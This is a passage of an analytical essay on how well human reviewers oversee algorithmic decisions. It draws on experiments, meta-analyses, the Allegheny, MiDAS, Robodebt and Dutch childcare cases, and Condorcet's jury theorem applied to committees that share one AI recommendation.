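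Barot describes an experiment in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and some without. Overall, the clinicians did about equally well with or without a recommendation, and worse than the system alone. But when the recommendation was wrong, those who saw it did worse than those who had none. Average performance can therefore hide a loss that appears only when the system is wrong, which is when the reviewer is supposed to help.

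The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *f*. In forecasting experiments that Barot reviews, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer a human forecast, even when the human's error rate was up to twice as high. A grants officer who remembers one absurd automated rejection may start to overrule sound ones.

Warning people about automation bias doesn't remove it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The order of work may matter more. In another study that Barot discusses, doctors made better or worse diagnoses depending on the quality of the advice they saw, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. She suggests that they may have had no chance to form a view before they saw the advice. Green,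 who is generally pessimistic about oversight, accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. This fits the idea of having the officer read the proposal before seeing its score, though the extra time reduces the saving that justified the software.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which corresponds to level 4 on the scale of automation described earlier.

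People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). This second benchmark is demanding because an organisation rarely knows in advance whether its staff or its software will do better.

The average combines gains and losses. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the AI's output.

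A set of experiments illustrates this. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People classifying birds in pictures were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

Reviewers in the hotel task raised the error rate from the AI's 27 per cent to 31 per cent. By the review formula, they must have changed at least 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Reviewers in the bird task lowered the error rate from 27 to 10 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy alone does not determine whether a reviewer is useful.

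Most of these experiments predate the current generation of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, about 9 per cent, could support the second comparison, because the other experiments did not measure the AI alone. Most of this research can therefore help an employer decide whether to give staff an AI tool, but it does not show whether the tool would do better without the staff.

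Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained its output. The 2026 result is exploratory and does not show whether people caught more of the AI's errors. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The grants committee might therefore have software check budgets and dates while an officer judges the science, instead of having both judge everything.

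*AutoAnalysis* is a largely automated process. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. The results closely match those from 2024, which people compiled by hand from almost entirely different studies, so a gross error is less likely.

Each analysis combines experiments on very different tasks, and the results vary widely, so neither average is a forecast for a particular office. But both averages give good reason to doubt that adding a person to accurate software makes it more accurate.

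### Routine work and sudden failure

Most of these experiments test software under normal conditions, but an organisation may keep a reviewer mainly to catch failures. For example, a database might stop supplying applicants' publication records, causing the software to score everyone as if they had published nothing.

Research on cockpits, control rooms and similar settings suggests that more automation improves routine results but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the systems in each by how much they automated. More automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34).

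The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure comes from six experiments at most. By analogy, a grants officer who receives a summary of each proposal may notice a failure sooner than one who receives a recommendation to reject. The analogy is loose, since taking over an aircraft's controls is a different task from reading a file. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt such predictions, partly because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

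Newer experiments support the general pattern. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had participants direct simulated air traffic with software that helped detect conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been working with less automation stepped in faster than those who had been working with more. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own experiments that people came to rely more over time on AI assistance designed for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece without figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

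The formula helps to show how often software must fail before a reviewer is worth having as a safeguard. Suppose the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time in a normal week and 40 per cent in a week with a data fault. The officer in the table raises the error rate from 2 to about 3 per cent in normal weeks and lowers it from 40 to about 21 per cent in faulty weeks. Review reduces the year's total errors only if more than about one week in twenty is faulty. An officer who notices a run of strange results can also have the software stopped before the week is over, an important benefit that this calculation leaves out.

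### How Allegheny's screeners handled wrong scores

Allegheny had such a fault for some time after the launch. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the information about families, so the scores screeners saw were sometimes wrong, mostly by small amounts. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners saw and did, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

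The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among cases that the model would label mandatory when calculated correctly, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The screeners did not follow the label blindly either. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. If the label had triggered investigations automatically, a social worker would have visited every mistakenly flagged family. The screeners prevented 43 per cent of these investigations, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

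The results were more striking where the fault had made the score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second. So the screeners seem to have picked out families who needed help rather than disagreeing with the software at random.

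It is less certain that they recognised the scores as wrong. They may have reached their own view from the call and the records and given the score little weight when it did not fit. This works just as well for the families, but it matters for the organisation because screeners who work around bad scores do not tell anyone that the database is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have detected the fault if they had seen the values behind each score, but that seeing them might also have discouraged screeners from checking the original records.

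They attribute the good results partly to conditions that other offices may lack. The screeners could still consult the original data, which was correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Nobody knows whether people who have never done the job without the software would do as well. The study was retrospective, so it cannot separate the effects of these conditions.

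### What an override rate can show

The Allegheny figures are a rare measurement of how often people in a working public service override software and whether they choose the right cases. The override rate was 34 per cent for Allegheny's mandatory flags and 38 per cent for the flags at the "la Caixa" Foundation. The two tasks were very different, and neither rate measures accuracy. An Allegheny screener could have good reasons to override a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

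Other evidence on overrides is less encouraging. Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and so detained more people than the tool advised. Some of these studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London made the opposite mistake with live facial recognition, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

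Some regulators treat constant agreement with software as a sign that human review is only nominal. That suspicion is reasonable when officers never disagree, but a target for overrides would be a mistake. In the table above, when the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the officer overrides it in 6.8 per cent, and about three-quarters of those overrides are correct. When the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the officer overrides it in about 3 per cent, and only a third of those overrides are correct. Pressing the officer to disagree more often in the second case would probably lead to more wrong decisions.

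### Green's case against relying on oversight

In his review of 41 policy documents, Green argues that these problems undermine the law as well as individual offices. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The first approach invites the nominal review described earlier, and the second relies on discretion that people often use badly. The third usually requires reviewers to have authority to override the algorithm, understand it and remain independent of it. Green argues that authority to override does not improve outcomes, that explanations often increase trust in wrong outputs, and that independence is very hard to achieve.

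His second criticism is that these policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. If that person cannot check it effectively, public scrutiny fades even though the doubts are unresolved. The policies also shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to address them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no use if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. Green adds that if a score does change sentences, it needs to be good enough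 for that purpose, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it good enough.

He adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve every problem. They could correct a facial recognition system's false matches, but people who object to police surveillance would object just as much to a system that always identified the right person. Better review could even make such a system harder to oppose.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing its use of the algorithm. Some uses should be off limits altogether. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

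- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

If the plan includes human oversight, the agency must also provide evidence that the oversight works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and must approve it before the agency can start. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

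The first stage would help the grants committee in practice by requiring it to estimate *d* and *f* before relying on the officer. The committee could give the officer a set of past applications, including some with deliberate errors in the software's output, and count the errors the officer corrects and the correct results the officer spoils. This test would take few resources, but officers who know they are being tested may be unusually careful.

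In the second stage, a council's vote can give false reassurance just as a reviewer's signature can, especially if the members lack the time or expertise to question the agency's report. The procedure would also hold new software to a standard that the existing human process may never have met. If unaided staff make many mistakes, those mistakes continue during a long approval process. This matters because the meta-analyses found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone.

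### When reviewers can help

The evidence does not support Green's pessimism in every setting. Allegheny's screeners reduced the damage from a real fault, and people in the bird experiment corrected most of the AI's mistakes. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result and calls for more research on how to improve oversight. He also rejects simply removing the reviewer, which Michigan's unemployment agency did with its MiDAS fraud system. The disagreement is mainly about what to assume before anyone has tested a particular form of review. For high-stakes decisions, Green's default assumption that it will fail seems right.

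Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk effectively. The person needs causal power, so that their intervention changes the result, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a problem and know what to do about it. They also need self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the work, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent the harm.

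An officer may meet three of these conditions and still be ineffective. One who has full authority, the complete file and a wish to help will miss errors after six hours of near-identical cases. An alert, well-informed officer may mainly want to clear the queue. Most of the legal requirements in the previous section concern power and knowledge. Attention and motivation depend more on workload, targets and how managers react to an override, which laws can do less to change.

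Software can also direct the person's attention to where it is most useful. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right one is among them. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts alone, and if it contains several, a person chooses from them. This restricted choice made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. However, the person no longer reviews the single-answer cases, so any errors in them go unnoticed.

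Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on one person and one machine. In her view, people develop the expertise to oversee software through their relations with colleagues, developers and those affected by the decisions. She worries that a confident AI output may discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. Her argument is theoretical, but it fits some of the other evidence. Participants in the grading workshops wanted to exchange views with other reviewers, and Allegheny's screeners had to discuss an override with a supervisor, which may have helped as well as hindered them.

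Contact with developers could help stop reviewers from working around a fault without reporting it. If three officers each correct a missing publication list, each may think it is an isolated mistake, but if they compare notes and tell the developer, the developer can repair the database and prevent many more errors. The people affected can also contribute knowledge that no officer has. An applicant who receives the software's summary of their record before the decision can see at once that two papers are missing, whereas an officer would have to know the papers existed to look for them.

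## Public agencies that removed the reviewer

Michigan and Australia both took officials out of decisions about whether people had been overpaid benefits, and both governments later had to re-examine those decisions. These cases are the closest thing to large-scale evidence of what happens when a public agency drops individual review. But neither was an experiment, and each agency also relied on a faulty rule about income, so anyone who cites them in favour of human review has to separate the effect of removing the reviewer from the effect of the rule.

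### How Michigan's software made a fraud finding

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to deal with suspected fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) reports that one aim was to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the cuts removed nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

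MiDAS worked from fixed rules, known as logic trees, that the agency had written. A ruling of December 2020 in a lawsuit by accused claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, sets out the process:

1. The software compared employers' wage records with what the claimant had reported and looked for mismatches.
2. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, online or by post.
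3. The claimant had 10 days to reply online, or 14 days by post.
4. If no reply arrived in time, the software recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
5. The software sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
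6. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

A member of staff could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but none of them required one.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of establishing. In practice, it treated failure to answer its questionnaire as proof of intent. Because the search went back six years, many of the people it wrote to had long since stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. Some had moved. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to make sure claimants did not think the questionnaire was voluntary, but the agency's new form did not mention that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

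The agency's own arithmetic could create the mismatch. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he had said he was out of work, so he appeared to have been working while claiming benefits.

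The sums were large for people who had recently lost a job. The agency billed Patti Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Penalties and interest in the agency's fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. This revenue is unlikely to have encouraged anyone to look for mistakes.

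### What the two error rates compare

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later had staff re-examine the old ones. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed.

| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
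| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

A reversal means that the finding of fraud was wrong, but the claimant may still have owed money. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

Accounts of MiDAS usually quote an error rate of 93 per cent instead, which comes from an earlier, partial review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state looked at 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it reviewed. Associated Press (2017) reported 93 per cent as the error rate for cases that the software had decided alone. If all 22,427 are among the 40,195 in the later review, the reversal rate for the remaining automated cases was about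 74 per cent. The later review's 85 per cent is therefore the better figure for the system as a whole.

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent may be due to differences between the cases rather than to human review, because nobody assigned cases to the two tracks at random. The software started all of them, and some then went to an investigator for further review or action. If those cases tended to have better evidence, the second track would have had a lower error rate even if the investigators had done nothing useful.

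By a rough calculation, investigators would have had to throw out 86 per cent of the wrong accusations to produce the gap alone, twice the share of mistaken flags that Allegheny's screeners stopped. This assumes that both tracks began with the same mix, 85 wrong accusations and 15 right ones in every 100. Investigators who cleared a claimant left no fraud finding to count later, so to get the error rate down to 44 per cent they would have had to throw out about 73 of the 85 wrong accusations while keeping all 15 right ones. That isn't impossible, but a difference in the cases themselves probably explains a good part of the gap.

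The investigators also had limited freedom to decide. The court found that staff who made fraud findings applied the same logic trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant failed to answer. A person's name in a file did not guarantee that a person had made the decision. Kristen Mendyk's file lists a staff member's username as having opened three fraud cases, but the findings are marked "batch", the label for an automatic step. The system moved her cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed the file still gave the opinion that an examiner had made the decisions.

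*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which the agency published halfway through its review, covers 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding rested on averaging wages over a whole quarter, as in Grifka's case, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13 per cent of the cases reviewed.

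Human involvement therefore did little about the largest source of error on that track, because the error was in the agency's rule. An officer who divides by 13 as instructed gets the same wrong answer as the software. (Some of these claimants may have been working after all. The agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers would not.)

Michigan could have followed CSG's recommendation that MiDAS only suggest a decision for an examiner to review. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, much like the screeners in Allegheny. CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. Examiners working under that advice would have caught some mistakes but been under pressure to agree with MiDAS.

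### How little checking would have exposed the fault

The agency did not need to review every case to discover that something was badly wrong. Suppose a supervisor had picked two automated fraud findings at random and asked someone to phone the claimants and their employers. If 85 per cent of findings are wrong, the chance that both are right is 0.15², or about 2 per cent. The chance of finding at least one wrong is

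1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, or about 98 per cent.

A sample of 20 cases would be harder to dismiss as bad luck than one bad case out of two. It would contain about 17 wrong findings on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is below one in 10,000. One person could review 20 cases in perhaps a week. Even this small over-the-loop check would have given the agency reason to stop the system within weeks of the launch.

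Samples this small reveal only gross failures. If the software were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a supervisor who checked two files would have only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing an error, and would need to check about 150 for a 95 per cent chance. Whether the check catches an error also depends on what the checker compares the finding with. Someone who checked the 20 files against the logic trees would have found nearly all of them in order, since the software had applied the trees correctly. To find the fault, the checker would have to go back to the claimant, the employer and the law.

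That may be why the agency's own enquiries did not settle the matter. According to testimony in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, two senior officials had looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud, and had concluded that it did not. One of them, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, also testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud but that the agency did not follow his advice. The agency's director said she had known of no problems beyond occasional hiccups. She ordered the shutdown in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

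The results of appeals were another warning. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state audit found fraud upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals. An agency can discount such a figure by arguing that people with good cases are the ones who appeal, which is partly true, but that argument would not apply to a random sample of cases.

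### Robodebt and the income rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how it came about. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces much of the Commission's overview, which describes the work before and after the change.

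For years, the Department of Human Services had compared tax records with the incomes that benefit recipients declared. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the same as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

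Between these two arrangements came a manual version, which helps to separate the effects of the rule from those of removing the officers.

| | Earlier reviews | Manual version, 2015 | Online scheme, from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handled the case | An officer | An officer | Mostly software |
| What could establish a debt | Details from the recipient and employer; averaged income only in limited circumstances | Income data from the tax office, if the recipient did not respond | The same data, averaged automatically unless the recipient supplied something better |
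| Scale | About 20,000 files a year | A trial | 20,000 letters a week |

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Averaging spreads total income evenly over the period the employer reported, often a full year, so it assigns income to fortnights in which the person earned nothing. The Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. An officer who followed the 2015 procedure would have raised the same invalid debt as the software did a year later, and a signature on each debt notice would not have made the scheme lawful.

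Removing the officers caused a separate harm, because recipients now had to find the evidence that officers had previously collected, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect to average most people's income by default. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

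Numbers on this scale depended on automation. The department had identified 866,857 discrepancies for the first three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, reviewing them would have taken more than 43 years, and complaints about averaging would have reached the department long before the officers finished. The debts were invalid because the rule was unlawful, but there were so many of them so quickly in large part because the officers had been removed.

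But the decisions to average income and to remove the officers were linked. The tax office held totals that employers had reported, not fortnightly pay, so a lawful calculation required someone to obtain the missing details. Averaging used an assumption in place of those details, which let the department do without the officers and book the savings. A rule that required actual fortnightly figures would have been much harder to automate.

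Comparing results before and after the change has the same weakness as comparing Michigan's two tracks. Officers had been reviewing the most promising files. The Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money for the years in question, leaving the online scheme with weaker cases from the start.

The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, nearly three years after public criticism had made its faults obvious. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all the debts it had raised wholly or partly through averaging.

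### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Officials played a larger part in the Dutch affair, and the harm was at least as serious. According to Gilman, the tax authorities adopted an automated system in 2013 to identify fraud in childcare benefits. Its algorithm associated low income and ethnic minority status with a risk of fraud. The authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents, disproportionately from those groups, and demanded repayments and fines that often ran to thousands of euros. Most of the accusations resulted from administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting. The state took more than 1,600 children from affected families into foster care.

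Much of this resulted from human choices. Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why they were under suspicion or which documents were missing. Officials concealed how the system worked and misled parliament about it. A parliamentary investigation criticised a basic mistrust of recipients, which followed from an assumption that 80 per cent of them were fraudsters.

Gilman does not describe how closely officials examined individual files, so her account is weak evidence about case-by-case review. It does suggest one limit of such review, because a reviewer who believes that four in five recipients are cheating will probably see a fraud flag as confirmation. Adding reviewers who share that belief would not help the parents much. In Robodebt, by contrast, an officer who phoned the employer could at least have found out what somebody had earned.

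### Who had to answer for the harm

The Michigan litigation separated the state's liability from that of the people who worked for it. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants sued the agency itself for violating their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (Associated Press, 2022) reported that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that the state is liable for harm it causes by violating constitutional rights. The state settled with about 3,000 people for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

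The plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, the federal case, sued officials and contractors. The contractors argued that MiDAS had not injured the claimants because people had also been involved in deciding their cases. The district court rejected this argument because the findings followed the same logic trees whether a person or MiDAS made them. It allowed the claims against two companies to proceed, and the companies later settled for $120,000 and $60,000.

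The claims against officials failed. In 2021 the district court dismissed three officials who had not shaped the policies or the forms, including the head of the collections unit, who had no power to stop a collection. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to the remaining two, the agency's former director and the head of its policy unit, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (published on FindLaw). It held that no clearly established law made these procedures unlawful for the four remaining claimants, who had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional.

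This is close to Bovens's problem of many hands. The state paid, while the people who wrote the rules, coded them and collected the money could each blame someone else. The director lost her post, though, in January 2017, when the state moved her to special projects. In a federal settlement that month, the agency also agreed to have trained staff review all potential fraud cases and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) presents these terms as practices the agency had already adopted.

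Australia's Royal Commission could examine conduct that a claim for damages might never have reached. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. The proposal prepared for Cabinet the following month left out averaging and claimed that no legislation was required. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She was also dismayed at how little the Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other checks had done to hinder the scheme.

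A sealed chapter of Holmes's report referred individuals for further investigation. She also recommended changing the law so that the public service commissioner could inquire into the conduct of former agency heads, who can otherwise escape scrutiny by leaving. For automated decisions, she recommended a clear route to review, an explanation in plain language, publication of the business rules and algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. She did not recommend requiring an officer to approve each decision. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle and promised to consider the legal framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

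The Dutch government took collective political responsibility by resigning in January 2021, after the parliamentary investigation. It promised the victims compensation of up to 30,000 euros, but many had to wait for it.

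## Groups whose members all consult the same system

An organisation can guard against one reviewer's mistakes by giving the decision to a committee of five, but this protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If all five consult the same software before they vote, one wrong recommendation can mislead most of them, and their vote will then confirm the error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

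In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is right, such as whether a proposed experiment is feasible. It assumes that an odd number of people vote, that each is right with the same probability *p*, and that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake on a question doesn't make another member more likely to get it wrong.

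If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and adding members brings it closer to always being right. The opposite holds if *p* is below one half, and adding members then makes the majority less accurate.

Suppose that each of the five members of the grants committee is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
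- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members are right. The probabilities add up to the majority's chance of being right, 83.7 per cent. With eleven equally accurate members, it would be 92.2 per cent.

The committee is more accurate than its members because they misjudge different proposals. When one member misjudges a proposal, there is still a 65 per cent chance that at least three of the other four judge it correctly. If all the members always misjudged the same proposals, the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the committee.

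Even without software, real committee members are never fully independent, because they read the same file and an inflated reference letter can fool all of them. The figure of 83.7 per cent is therefore optimistic for a committee of people who are each right 70 per cent of the time.

### One recommendation for five members

Now suppose the office shows all five members the same recommendation, from a program that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each member independently follows it with probability 0.75, whether or not it is right, and otherwise ignores it and judges as before.

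Because everyone sees the same recommendation, the calculation has to treat right and wrong recommendations separately.

| | Advice right (80% of cases) | Advice wrong (20% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member is right | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 92.5% | 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5% | 77.5% |
| The majority is right | 99.6% | 4.1% | 80.5% |

The majority's figures come from repeating the earlier calculation with 0.925 and then 0.175 in place of 0.7. The last column weights the two cases by how often they occur, so the majority's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.996 + 0.2 × 0.041 = 0.805.

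The advice raises each member's accuracy from 70 to 77.5 per cent but lowers the committee's from 83.7 to 80.5 per cent. A manager who tested the members one at a time would miss the committee's decline and conclude that the software was helping.

The committee also comes very close to full automation, although five people nominally oversee the program. Each member disagrees with the program in 9.5 per cent of cases, but the majority disagrees with it in only 1.1 per cent, because a member who disagrees is usually outvoted. When the program is wrong, the committee corrects the error about 4 per cent of the time, whereas one of these members working alone would correct it 17.5 per cent of the time.

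### How much depends on reliance

The result depends a good deal on how likely each member is to follow the program's advice. Only this probability varies in the table.

| Probability of following | One member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 72.5% | 84.6% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Advice that members follow occasionally works like an extra opinion and improves the vote slightly. This benefit disappears once they follow it just under 40 per cent of the time. Above that rate, the advice displaces too much of their own judgement, and the committee would do better without it. A bigger committee does not solve the problem. With eleven members who follow the advice three-quarters of the time, the majority is right 80.1 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points less than the same eleven people would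 achieve unaided.

The assumption that members can't tell good advice from bad also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgements with and without an AI's advice, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's initial answers, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. If the committee's members behaved like this, the shared advice would raise the majority's accuracy from 83.7 to 87.7 per cent.

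So shared advice does not always make a vote worse. The members in the worked example rely on the software heavily and uncritically. People in many experiments rely on it less, but most of them worked alone, and discussion may change how a group treats the advice.

### Groups and individuals with the same risk score

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with online workers, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, the risk score at issue in *Loomis*. Ninety-three people worked alone, and another 233 worked in 92 groups that were meant to have three members each. The groups discussed every case in a chatroom until they agreed.

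The groups' answers matched the COMPAS prediction more often than the individuals' answers did, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Groups and individuals were about equally accurate, with no significant difference. COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of the profiles in the pool, so agreeing with it more often could not have made the groups much more accurate.

The groups may have relied on the prediction more because it could influence a decision twice. In the chat logs, members used it as a reference point for their first opinions, and some groups used it again to settle disagreements.

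Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging cases relied less on COMPAS, but they were no more accurate.

The experiment had no groups working without COMPAS, so it cannot show whether the prediction made group decisions better or worse. Assignment was also not perfectly random, because anyone who waited more than five minutes for partners joined the people working alone. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that discussion pushes a group towards the heavier reliance in the worked example.

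### Whether different systems restore independence

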